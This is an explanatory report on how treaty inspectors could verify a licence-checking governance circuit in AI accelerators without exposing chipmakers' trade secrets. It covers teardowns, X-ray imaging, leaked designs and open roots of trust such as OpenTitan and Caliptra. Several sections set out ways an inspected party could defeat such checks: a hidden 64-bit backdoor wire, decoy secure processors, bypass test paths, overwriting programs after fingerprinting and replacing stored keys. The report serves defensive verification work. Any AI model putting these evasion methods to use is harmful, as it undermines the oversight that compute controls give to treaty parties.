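# Protecting proprietary chip designs when treaty inspectors check for a governance feature

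## What inspectors would need to check in a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers of the largest models run thousands of accelerators together for months. Very few companies can supply them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of proposed AI treaties. Chips are also physical objects, so they are easier to count and control than data or algorithms. For these reasons, several proposals for an international AI agreement would require a governance feature in the chip itself, meaning a circuit that lets outsiders check or enforce rules on the chip's use.

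An agreement that relies on a governance feature in chips needs inspectors, acting for the other parties, who can confirm that the feature is present and works. The inspected party (the state and the companies whose chips the inspectors examine) has good reason to keep them away from the design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect intense resistance from firms and their home states to any mutual checking that would expose the trade secrets behind leading chips, because those states would see the exposure as an economic and even a military risk. They add that a checking method that protected these secrets would let states build verification into the fastest hardware available. Without one, states may have to settle for simpler, slower chips that inspectors can examine directly.

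### From hardware description to finished chip

Engineers design a chip by writing a hardware description, in a language such as Verilog, that specifies which values the circuit stores on each tick of its clock, where it sends them, and under what conditions. Synthesis software translates this text into a netlist, the list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. A line meaning "start the job if someone has requested it and the licence is valid" might become a single AND gate with two input wires and one output wire.

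Other software then places every gate and routes the wires through a stack of metal layers. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The designer sends it to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry turns the drawing into masks, patterned plates used to print each layer onto a silicon wafer with light. It distorts the shapes slightly to compensate for the way light blurs at these dimensions. After printing, the foundry or a packaging firm cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each one beside its memory and tests it.

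| Stage | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | The circuit's behaviour, as text | The designer; outside suppliers keep the source of blocks they license to it |
| Netlist | Gates and connections | The designer, and any contractor that does its physical design |
| Layout | The shapes on every layer | The designer and the foundry |
| Masks | The printing plates for each layer | The foundry, or a mask maker working for it |
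| Finished chip | The circuit itself | Whoever buys it |

Each step loses information that would help someone reading the design. Synthesis removes most of the engineers' names and comments, and a layout contains only shapes. An inspector who has only the finished chip must therefore work backwards from tens of billions of transistors to find out what any part is for, while the designer can look it up. Every file in the chain is secret to some party, and the designer cannot always disclose everything, even if it wants to. It may have licensed some blocks from other firms under confidentiality terms, and the foundry keeps its manufacturing process secret from its own customers.

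### A secure processor that approves the workload

Suppose a treaty lets accelerators above a certain speed run only workloads that an agreed authority has licensed. Each of these accelerators contains a small secure processor on the same piece of silicon. Before a job starts, the host computer sends the secure processor the job's program and a licence. The secure processor computes a short digital fingerprint of the program and checks that the licence carries the authority's signature over that fingerprint. If it does, the secure processor switches on a wire called *approve*. The scheduler, the circuit that hands work to the accelerator's computing cores, can start a job only while *approve* is on.

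*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip. The processor saves snapshots of the AI chip's memory or controls which other chips it may exchange data with, and sits in an enclosure that could destroy the chip on detecting tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this arrangement with one that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling whether a piece of essential logic can work. The single processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. An attacker has to defeat many of the scattered blocks, though they have no common protective boundary.

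The feature is small in either case. Ansari cites a design in which each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Ansari lists this kind of on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would be another four years before enough chips in use had it.

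### What the inspectors have to establish

The cheapest inspection would be to try the chip out. The inspectors submit a job without a licence and nothing happens; they submit a licensed one and it runs. But suppose the correct circuit is

*start* = *request* AND *approve*

and the inspected party has built

*start* = *request* AND (*approve* OR *d*),

where the wire *d* turns on only when a certain 64-bit register holds one particular value that the inspected party chose. The two circuits behave identically in every test that does not hit that value. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so inspectors trying a billion of them every second would need some 585 years to go through them all, and that assumes they know which register to try. A hidden circuit like this is a backdoor (the hardware-security literature also speaks of hardware Trojans). Watching the chip from outside will not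 reveal it, and this is why inspectors would ask for design files.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, divides the problem in two. Inspectors must verify that the manufactured chip, or at least its security circuitry, matches the claimed design, and that the claimed design contains no backdoor.

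To match a chip to its design, inspectors would first compare the manufactured chip with the claimed layout. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this by taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer under a microscope. Inspectors would then have to show that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist "with no analog additions". That condition matters because a netlist describes logic gates, and a saboteur can add something other than a logic gate to the layout. For example, a tiny capacitor might gain a little charge each time a neighbouring wire switches, and flip a stored bit once it is full.

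Inspectors could get from layout to netlist by extracting the circuit from the drawing, as chip companies already do in patent disputes and failure analysis. They could also re-run the designer's software and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues think this would be difficult because the software may not give the same result twice and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once.

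If all of this succeeds, the inspectors know that the inspected party built what it declared, but the declared design may itself have included *d*. So somebody has to examine that design. In the example, this means showing that the secure processor is there, that it verifies signatures correctly, and that only a valid licence can switch on *approve*. Baker and colleagues list formal verification (mathematical proof that a circuit or program meets its specification), attacks by hired experts and ordinary test cases as the available tools, and they describe all three as technically ambitious at the strength a treaty would need.

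Inspectors would also need to check the firmware, the low-level code that the secure processor runs. A chip normally reports on its own firmware at start-up, so malicious firmware could falsely report that it is clean. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to image the memory that holds the first start-up code, which the manufacturer often fixes permanently in the silicon.

A secure processor could pass all of these examinations and still have no control over the chip. In a footnote about open-source security processors, whose designs anyone can read, Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would have to confirm that the block is functionally part of the chip, since it might be a decoy. In the example, a decoy is easy to build. The secure processor could be genuine and check signatures perfectly, while the *approve* wire runs to a gate whose output isn't connected to anything.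 Or *approve* could control the scheduler, while a second path, perhaps left over from factory testing, delivers work to the cores without passing through the scheduler.

The decoy problem makes the conflict over trade secrets hard to avoid. If inspectors had to check only the secure processor, the inspected party could disclose that half a percent of the chip and keep the rest secret. But the evidence that the secure processor matters lies outside it, in the scheduler and everything else that can send work to the cores. Even if a designer narrowed the search by making the scheduler the only route to the cores, inspectors would have to verify that no other route exists, which is a claim about the whole chip. Harack and colleagues note that, in verification generally, a state can easily show that something exists, whereas showing that something does not exist may take a great deal of evidence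 of many kinds.

Harack and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Baker and colleagues about checking finished chips. They write that no known technique can image a leading-edge chip's transistors without destroying the chip, and no known method can prove that two chips are identical, so a state that took dozens of chips apart would have no guarantee about the rest. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Baker and colleagues propose inspecting a random sample, and Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can constrain a cheater who must alter many chips, as is likely under a limit on large training runs. Their objection is strongest where a single altered chip would do the damage, for instance by giving a third party access to sensitive data inside a cluster that everyone else trusts.

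### The designer as a suspect

Research on malicious circuits often addresses a different problem, in which a company sends its chip layout to a foundry abroad and fears that someone there will add a malicious circuit. In this scenario, the designer is honest and has a trustworthy original, so the task is to compare the manufactured chip with that original. Baker and colleagues observe that the literature often, though not always, treats the manufacturer or the assembly and testing company as the untrusted party.

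Under a treaty, the inspected party's government may want to cheat, and it could direct the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user to work together against the inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which rely on trusting at least one of them. If inspectors trusted the designer, for example, they could let it confirm that the layout matches its own hardware description and skip much of the work described above. If they can't trust the designer, they have no trusted original to check against, only the inspected party's claim about what the original is.

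Signed firmware doesn't protect against a designer under orders, because designers usually hold the cryptographic keys that authorise updates and could sign one that makes the secure processor approve everything. Baker and colleagues say the system therefore needs a secure way to revoke keys, which is already common in cryptographic systems. A designer could also misstate a chip's speed, which would matter under any rule that counts computing operations. Inspectors could estimate the speed by comparing the chip with known ones, or determine it precisely by imaging the chip and working out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle.

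China has already suspected a foreign designer of building backdoors into a chip. Nvidia made the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market, cutting its performance to fit American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington cleared the way for sales to resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting material. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post arguing that kill switches and built-in backdoors would weaken everyone's security. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged domestic companies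 from buying the chip.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia published no design files that could have ruled one out. A denial is easy to make, so Nvidia's carried little weight with a suspicious government. The design files might have been more persuasive, but they were what Nvidia had most reason to keep secret. Treaty inspectors would have a harder task than China, which wanted to know that a remote shutdown circuit was absent. In the example above, the chip is supposed to contain a circuit that can stop it, and inspectors must confirm that it works and that the designer has not added another one, or a way around it, for its own use.

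### Law and diplomacy at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement requires anyone to put a governance feature in a chip or to let foreign inspectors look for one. In April, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and found that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are also the least mature. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, four include verification mechanisms on the chip and three include inspections of chip plants. Only two include both, one by Harack and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart.

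The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That list does not include chip features or inspections. After the meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military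 Situations* (2026).

American legislation has moved further, but with a narrower aim. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, addresses the smuggling of exported chips. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

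Verifying a chip's location does not necessarily require a new circuit. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would accept inspections of the buildings that house the chips, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the processor sends when it connects. Verification under the bill would show where a chip is but give nobody the power to switch it off.

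In March, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In all these arrangements, the American government relies on the designer to report on its own products.

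Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Such a processor would be similar to the secure processor in the example. The American government could use its courts to make Nvidia show that the licence check works. A foreign government that bought the same chip, or an inspector sent under a treaty, would not have that power.

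## What chipmakers protect, and what a bought chip already reveals

A netlist or layout contains secrets belonging to several firms. The designer's share includes the architecture, meaning how the computing cores divide up a calculation, how they reach memory, and how chips exchange data. Designers publish an outline of the architecture to attract customers, but they don't disclose the circuit techniques used to build it, such as a multiplier that uses less power or a wiring arrangement that lets the clock run faster.

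Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores from Arm and memory interfaces from Synopsys or Cadence. Vendors of these blocks earn most of their income from licences and a fee for every chip that contains the block (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026, *BlindMarket*). A customer wants to prove that a block works before paying for it, but the proof requires the design, and a customer who has the design can steal it. One industry standard encrypts the files so that the customer's software can process them but its engineers cannot read them. Attackers have found weaknesses in how commercial tools apply this standard.

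The foundry contributes its process rules, which include how close two wires may run, how each transistor behaves electrically, and a library of gates already drawn for that process. Customers receive them under confidentiality agreements. A layout reveals many of these rules because it contains billions of examples of what they permit.

Chipmakers keep test modes and cryptographic keys secret mainly for security. During factory testing, a machine can load chosen values into a chip's storage elements and read the results back. Someone who learned how to reopen that access on a working chip might extract its user's data. Inspectors would still want to know about test modes, in case one bypasses the secure processor. They do not need the designer's signing key, because the matching public key is enough to check a signature.

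A designer's unannounced products are more sensitive than anything it has on sale. A new accelerator usually reuses circuits from the last one, so a rival can learn something about the next chip even from the hardware description of the current one.

With so many owners, the designer cannot consent to disclosure on its own, and it may not hold every file. Some vendors supply only the outline of a block and the positions of its connections, and the foundry inserts the real shapes when it prepares the masks. American export rules also treat showing controlled chip technology to a foreign national as an export that may need a licence. A treaty could oblige each state to make its firms cooperate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemical plants. But an accelerator may combine an American design, British processor cores and a Taiwanese process, and an agreement between the United States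 and China would not bind all three owners.

### What a teardown recovers

If a rival could read these secrets off a chip it had bought, showing the files to inspectors would do the owners little harm. Rivals can learn some of them this way. Firms such as TechInsights, in Canada, take chips apart for clients who want to estimate a competitor's costs, look for patent infringement or find out who made a part. In October 2024, TechInsights found a processor die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, although American export rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

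Asadi's University of Florida lecture slides, *IC Reverse Engineering*, divide the reverse engineering of a chip into five steps. Technicians dissolve the package with acid or strip it with plasma, then polish and etch away the chip's layers one at a time. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope in a series of overlapping images. Software joins the images and traces the outlines of wires and transistors. Analysts then work out which gates these form and what the gates do.

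Asadi says that errors survive every step. Repeated patterns make the tiles hard for software to join, dust spoils images, and the recognition software needs retraining for each manufacturing technology. Automatic checks and manual correction catch many mistakes, but analysts find the worst ones only when they try to work out what the circuit does. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a process that read 99.9999 per cent of them correctly would still get 80,000 wrong.

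Public prices are scarce, but a rough calculation shows how long imaging a chip would take. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At 10 nanometres per pixel, the resolution of an electron-microscope image in Asadi's slides, one layer has about 8 trillion pixels. A microscope recording ten million pixels a second would take about nine days to image it. The transistor layers have details only a few tens of nanometres apart, and using pixels a quarter as wide would take sixteen times as long, or about five months a layer. A rich rival could shorten this by buying more microscopes and chips and stripping each chip to a different layer, as Baker and colleagues suggest inspectors might do.

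Most teardown clients want far less than a chip's full design. A patent dispute may concern only one block, and a cost estimate requires little more than the chip's size, manufacturing process and suppliers. Teardowns answer these questions well. They also show the transistors' dimensions and materials, but not the temperatures, gases and timings the foundry used to make them.

### What the law allows

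American law permits much of this. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a registered chip layout against copying for ten years, with an exception for reverse engineering. Anyone may reproduce the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate its techniques, and may use the results in a new layout if that layout is original. When Brooktree, a chip company, sued AMD for copying, AMD argued that it had reverse-engineered the chip and pointed to the records of its own design work. A jury still found against AMD, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992.

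Trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, so a rival that lawfully bought a chip may study the chip unless it has signed a contract forbidding this. Any patents on what it finds still apply. China's rules on chip layouts contain a reverse-engineering exception similar to the American one.

This tolerance does not extend to leaked files. A rival that used a stolen netlist would normally be liable even if it could, with enough effort, have recovered the same connections from a chip it had bought. This gives a chipmaker facing treaty inspections limited protection, because its remedy is a lawsuit, and an American judgment would have little effect on a state laboratory belonging to the other party to the treaty.

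### X-raying the whole chip

X-rays may do the same work without stripping layers. In 2019, researchers at the University of Southern California and Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institut described a method called ptychographic X-ray laminography. They aimed X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright beams, at a small region of a rotating, tilted chip. A detector recorded the patterns of scattered X-rays, and a computer turned them into a three-dimensional image. Earlier X-ray methods of this kind had needed samples no more than a few tens of micrometres across. Anthony Levi, a co-author, said in USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019), "With this technology, hiding intellectual property in a chip is over."

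*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip from a 16-nanometre process. The process name is a generation label, and the chip's finest wires lie about 64 nanometres apart, so an image this sharp can follow the wiring. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institut reported a resolution of 4 nanometres, though again on a small sample.

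X-ray imaging of a whole chip would be slow, however. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a careful scan of a piece of a 16-nanometre chip, made as a reference for judging a faster technique. The piece measured 25 by 93 micrometres and was 4 micrometres deep. The scan took 12.5 hours, and one stage of the computation took another 362 hours on eight graphics processors. At that scanning rate, one such instrument would need about 500 years to scan a chip as large as the H100. The 2023 laminography paper reports that better software saved time by a factor of up to 9.57. If the same factor applied to the whole job, it would still take about 50 years.

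A rival without access to a synchrotron can see much less. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial laboratory instruments typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The researchers' instrument resolves 160-nanometre features, but they expect synchrotrons will always outperform laboratory tools. They add that for the finest details, chip inspection relies on electron microscopy, which destroys the region it examines.

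X-rays therefore change little for a rival, which can destroy the chips it buys, but they matter more to inspectors who must return a chip in working order. Levi's claim is fair for the wiring of a small region chosen in advance, but nobody has shown that the method can read a whole accelerator.

### Files that a rival can edit

The chipmakers' best answer to the teardown argument is that a rival can adapt a design far more easily from its hardware description than from a teardown. Engineers with the hardware description can change it, rerun the synthesis software for another foundry and test the result. Even a successful teardown gives them only a netlist of the finished chip, recovered from images, with an unknown number of errors and with gates sized for one foundry's transistors. This matters for a Chinese firm that cannot use TSMC's leading processes, because it would have to rebuild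 the design for a domestic foundry.

The time it takes to copy a chip also protects its designer. A rival can begin a teardown only once the chip is on sale. It then needs years to recover the circuit, adapt it and have it manufactured, while Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year. Rivals cannot buy unreleased chips, and some accelerators never reach the open market. For years Google kept its own, called TPUs, in its data centres and only rented out time on them.

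The value of the files is harder to estimate. *Nvidia Hacked*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis about a 2022 break-in at Nvidia, called the possible release of Nvidia's complete Verilog a "complete disaster" and put the research and development behind the company's designs at $30 billion. That sum measures Nvidia's spending, not a rival's savings. A thief would still need a foundry, fast memory and the software that makes an accelerator usable. The files would most help a rival that has all of these and lacks only design experience.

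### Designs that may already have leaked

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues give another reason to think disclosure would do less harm than it seems: much leading AI chip design has "reportedly already been stolen". They cite two news reports, one about the 2022 attack on Nvidia and one about a Google engineer charged in 2024, but neither case quite supports the word "much".

Nvidia learned of the attack on 23 February 2022. It confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information", according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022). The attackers, Lapsus$, claimed to have a terabyte of data and published about 20 gigabytes, including source code, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*. The group then threatened to release "the entire silicon chip files"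 unless Nvidia made its drivers open source by 4 March, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*. The day before the deadline, SemiAnalysis still treated a full release of the Verilog as hypothetical. These accounts show that criminals claimed to hold Nvidia's chip files, but not that a competing designer obtained them.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Tom's Hardware reported that the material included low-level specifications for TPUs, their internal instruction sets and descriptions of whole systems. It also allegedly included designs for a chip Google had not yet announced, according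 to The Wire China (2024). The material would help a competitor decide what to build, but the published descriptions suggest it consisted more of specifications and system documents than of netlists or layouts.

Hackers took chip designs from the Dutch firm NXP between late 2017 and spring 2020, according to a Dutch newspaper's investigation relayed in Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers caught stealing chip designs from Dutch semiconductor firm NXP*. However, NXP is known for chips in cars and payment cards, not for large AI accelerators.

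A complete theft would weaken the case for secrecy only for the stolen generation of chips, and only against whoever has the files. The Google case also gives chipmakers a reason to fear inspections. Ding was an employee with access, and he copied material for 11 months. Any inspector allowed to read a design could also copy it.

How much an inspection would expose therefore depends on which evidence the inspectors receive. The table covers the case where a rival has already taken apart a chip of the current model and obtains the inspectors' evidence through a leak.

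| Evidence given to inspectors | What it adds to the rival's teardown | Whose secrets are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chip of a model on sale | Nothing | No one's, beyond what any buyer can learn |
| Chip not yet on sale | The findings of a teardown, before the launch | Designer, foundry |
| X-ray images of one region | Little, since electron microscopes show more | Designer, foundry |
| Layout | Every shape without imaging errors, and more of the process rules | Designer, foundry, block vendors |
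| Netlist | Every gate and connection without errors, in a form that engineers can adapt to another process | Designer, block vendors |
| Hardware description | Readable text that engineers can edit and reuse in later chips | Designer, block vendors |
| Test-mode documents | Possible access to data inside working chips | Designer, the chip's users |

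## Making the governance feature public and the rest of the chip private

Showing inspectors a published design reveals no secrets, so the simplest way to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy is to publish the governance feature in full and keep the rest of the chip private. This limits the dispute to where the feature connects to the rest of the chip.

### The guarantee processor

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a feature of this kind for AI accelerators. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a small open-source processor, and all data and instructions entering or leaving would pass through that processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls it the guarantee processor and proposes it as a substitute for the trusted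 third party that rival states are unlikely to find. It could block a job that broke an agreed rule, or sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number.

Inspectors fear that such a device will let forbidden jobs through, while the chip's owner fears that it will spy or switch the chip off. If the design is public, each side can search it for what it fears. Under the 2024 proposal, the owner could also compile the firmware from the public source, and no information would leave the device without the owner's permission and review. New firmware would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, so a designer under government orders could not push through an update alone.

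The processor might also stop the chip unless it received an update every three months or so. To keep this from being used against owners, the design could always let them return to a fixed, minimal set of rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that if someone finds a flaw in this fallback version, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation.

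Petrie and Aarne argue that the processor's design can be public without revealing trade secrets, because it is smaller and simpler than an accelerator and depends less on speed. This is convincing for the designer's secrets, since checking a signature requires none of the circuits that make an accelerator fast. But the foundry's secrets remain at risk, because inspectors would need the processor's layout to compare the silicon with the public design, and the layout would show some of the process rules. As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The configuration could be public, and the chip's regular structure might make physical alterations easier to spot.

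The enclosure's design is harder to make public than the processor's. In one version, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the device. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then wipes its keys and may blow fuses throughout the accelerator. In April 2025 only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the top American rating for this kind of protection, and little was public about how they worked. Petrie and Aarne say makers commonly rely on secrecy because attackers have a greater advantage against hardware than against cryptography. Even so, they think nation states could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

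Self-destruction could also hinder inspectors. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered burning the chip with nanothermite, a fast-reacting material, and noted that this might make the design harder for adversaries to reverse-engineer. Inspectors who wanted to take sample chips apart would face the same difficulty, so they would have to choose their samples before anyone sealed the enclosures and then make sure that nobody swapped the remaining chips.

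### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already do part of the guarantee processor's job. Both are roots of trust, small circuits that check a device's firmware as it starts and hold the keys the device uses to prove its identity. Google founded the OpenTitan project in 2018 and handed it to lowRISC, a non-profit company, a year later, according to OpenNET's *В Chromebook началась интеграция открытых чипов OpenTitan*. The design includes a processor, encryption units, a random-number generator and a key manager, and its licence lets anyone reuse them. Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. It sets a common method for processors, AI accelerators and network chips to prove their identity and report their firmware, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*.

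By 2026 both OpenTitan and Caliptra were in commercial chips. OpenTitan comes as a separate chip, Earl Grey, used in Chromebooks, and as a block called Darjeeling that can be built into server chips, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). The first Chromebooks with OpenTitan were two Dell models, with chips made by Nuvoton, and Google planned to use OpenTitan in its data centres in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?*. Caliptra is in server-management chips from ASPEED and in products from memory and networking companies that their supplier PUFsecurity (2026) does not name. None of these announcements identifies an AI accelerator that contains either design.

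Neither design is a governance feature yet. A root of trust can show which firmware a chip started with, but it doesn't control which jobs the chip may run afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest OpenTitan as a possible foundation for a guarantee processor and estimate that designing the new block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

Commercial products also show that an open core can be combined with proprietary circuits. Rambus, which sells security circuits, places its own block beside an unmodified Caliptra core. EE World reports that this block handles the traffic between the core, the host processor and the rest of the chip. PUFsecurity supplies key storage and a source of random numbers for Caliptra. In the running example, inspectors could read every line of the open core's code and satisfy themselves that it checks licences correctly, but the result would still reach the scheduler through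 another company's secret circuit.

OpenTitan's documents are not all public either. Anyone may build a chip from the design, but lowRISC gives full verification reports only to paying members, and integration and certification documents only to members in its higher tiers, according to its *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). A treaty body could get access to these documents cheaply by joining.

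### What crosses the boundary

Even if the secure processor in the example uses a public design, it still needs connections to the private part of the chip, and inspectors need to see both ends of each connection.

| Connection | Why the secure processor needs it | What its far end reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Licence from the host computer | To learn what the authority has approved | Very little, if the link follows a public standard |
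| Access to the job's program in memory | To compute the program's fingerprint | How the chip stores waiting jobs |
| Lock on that memory | To stop anyone changing the program after the check | Which other circuits can write there |
| *request* | To know that a job is waiting | How many queues feed the scheduler |
| *approve* | To let the job start | The logic that starts work on the cores |
| Stored copy of the authority's public key | To check the licence's signature | The storage circuit, and who can rewrite it |
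| Clock, power and reset | To run at all | How the chip manages power, and what can restart the secure processor |
| Factory test connections | To test the block after manufacture | Test modes that might also expose users' data |

Flaws in several of these connections could defeat even a perfect secure processor. Without the memory lock, the inspected party could submit a licensed program, wait for the secure processor to compute the program's fingerprint, and then overwrite the program with another. If the inspected party could replace the stored public key, it could sign its own licences. And if the scheduler ran programs when the secure processor sent no response, anyone who held the secure processor in reset could run any program.

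Apart from the test connections, most of this is routine supporting circuitry. It would reveal something about the chip's control circuits to a rival but nothing about how the multipliers work, so it is far less valuable than the netlist.

However, a list of connections could leave out a route, so the decoy problem returns. To check for missing routes, inspectors would have to start at the wires that set the cores working and trace backwards through every gate that can influence them. In a chip with one scheduler and one gate at its exit, this trace might cover only a small piece of the netlist, and the designer could blank out the rest. But if many units can start work on their own, the trace could spread through much of the chip. Designers could therefore reduce what they have to disclose by planning for inspection from the start. Petrie and Aarne warn that a feature spread throughout an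 accelerator would be hard to audit, and suggest dedicated blocks that the designer can publish.

### Making the accelerator depend on the block

Cryptography could strengthen the connection. Petrie and colleagues mention pairing an accelerator with a particular secure processor so that the accelerator cannot operate without it. For instance, programs might arrive encrypted, and the secure processor would release the key only after checking the licence. Cutting the *approve* wire or removing the secure processor would then leave the cores with unreadable instructions.

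That would stop someone who steals accelerators before the secure processor is attached. Petrie and colleagues regard vulnerability to such theft as a major weakness of putting the processor on a separate chip. It does much less against the designer, who could build a second entrance that accepts ordinary programs. Petrie and Aarne raise a similar problem with a scheme that encrypts the accelerator's essential firmware under a key that tampering destroys. An attacker who obtained one readable copy of the firmware could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Under a treaty no leak would be needed, because the inspectors suspect the designer, who already has a copy.

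With Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, inspectors can avoid much of the search inside the accelerator. The design puts the guarantee processor on an interlock, a component that forms the only path by which data and instructions can enter the chip. The interlock can work without information about the accelerator's internals, so the designer has less to explain. Inspectors would then check that every data connection leaving the accelerator ends at the interlock, which they can do by examining the circuit board and packaging rather than tens of billions of transistors.

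Inspectors would still have to place some trust in the accelerator's private circuitry. The inspected party could obtain a licence for a harmless program while a hidden circuit made the cores run part of the accompanying data as instructions instead. The interlock would not detect this, because the data would look ordinary. For a related scheme that uses network taps, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a random sample of programs on chips that both sides have secured, to check that the instructions do what the inspectors think they do. This would catch an accelerator that always misread a program, but it might miss a hidden circuit that acted only on a secret signal, unless the sampled data happened to contain that signal.

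### Makers that the inspectors trust

Baker and colleagues list publishing the feature as one of several ways to give inspectors a design they can examine. Besides using components that are already open, a company could publish a design it had kept secret. They suggest that greater confidence in the product's security would offset some of the company's loss, and that AI coding tools could help find the product's flaws. This might persuade a chip designer to release the circuit that starts jobs, but is unlikely to persuade it to release the design of its cores.

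The inspectors could also rely on a designer and foundry that they trust. Baker and colleagues give the example of the American Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, which accredits suppliers for sensitive chips. But rival countries are unlikely to trust the same suppliers. American inspectors visiting a Chinese data centre might accept a chip from an accredited American supplier, while the centre's owners would worry about American backdoors, as the Chinese regulator did with Nvidia's H20. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have no reason to accept the accreditation.

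The option becomes more useful if it covers only the secure processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote. If processors from the US, China and a third country each checked the licence, and a job needed approval from two of them, a backdoor in one could not approve or block a job by itself. They warn that extra processors might give a compromised one more opportunity to sabotage the accelerator. All three would also connect to the same private scheduler, and voting would not show that the scheduler obeys their decision.

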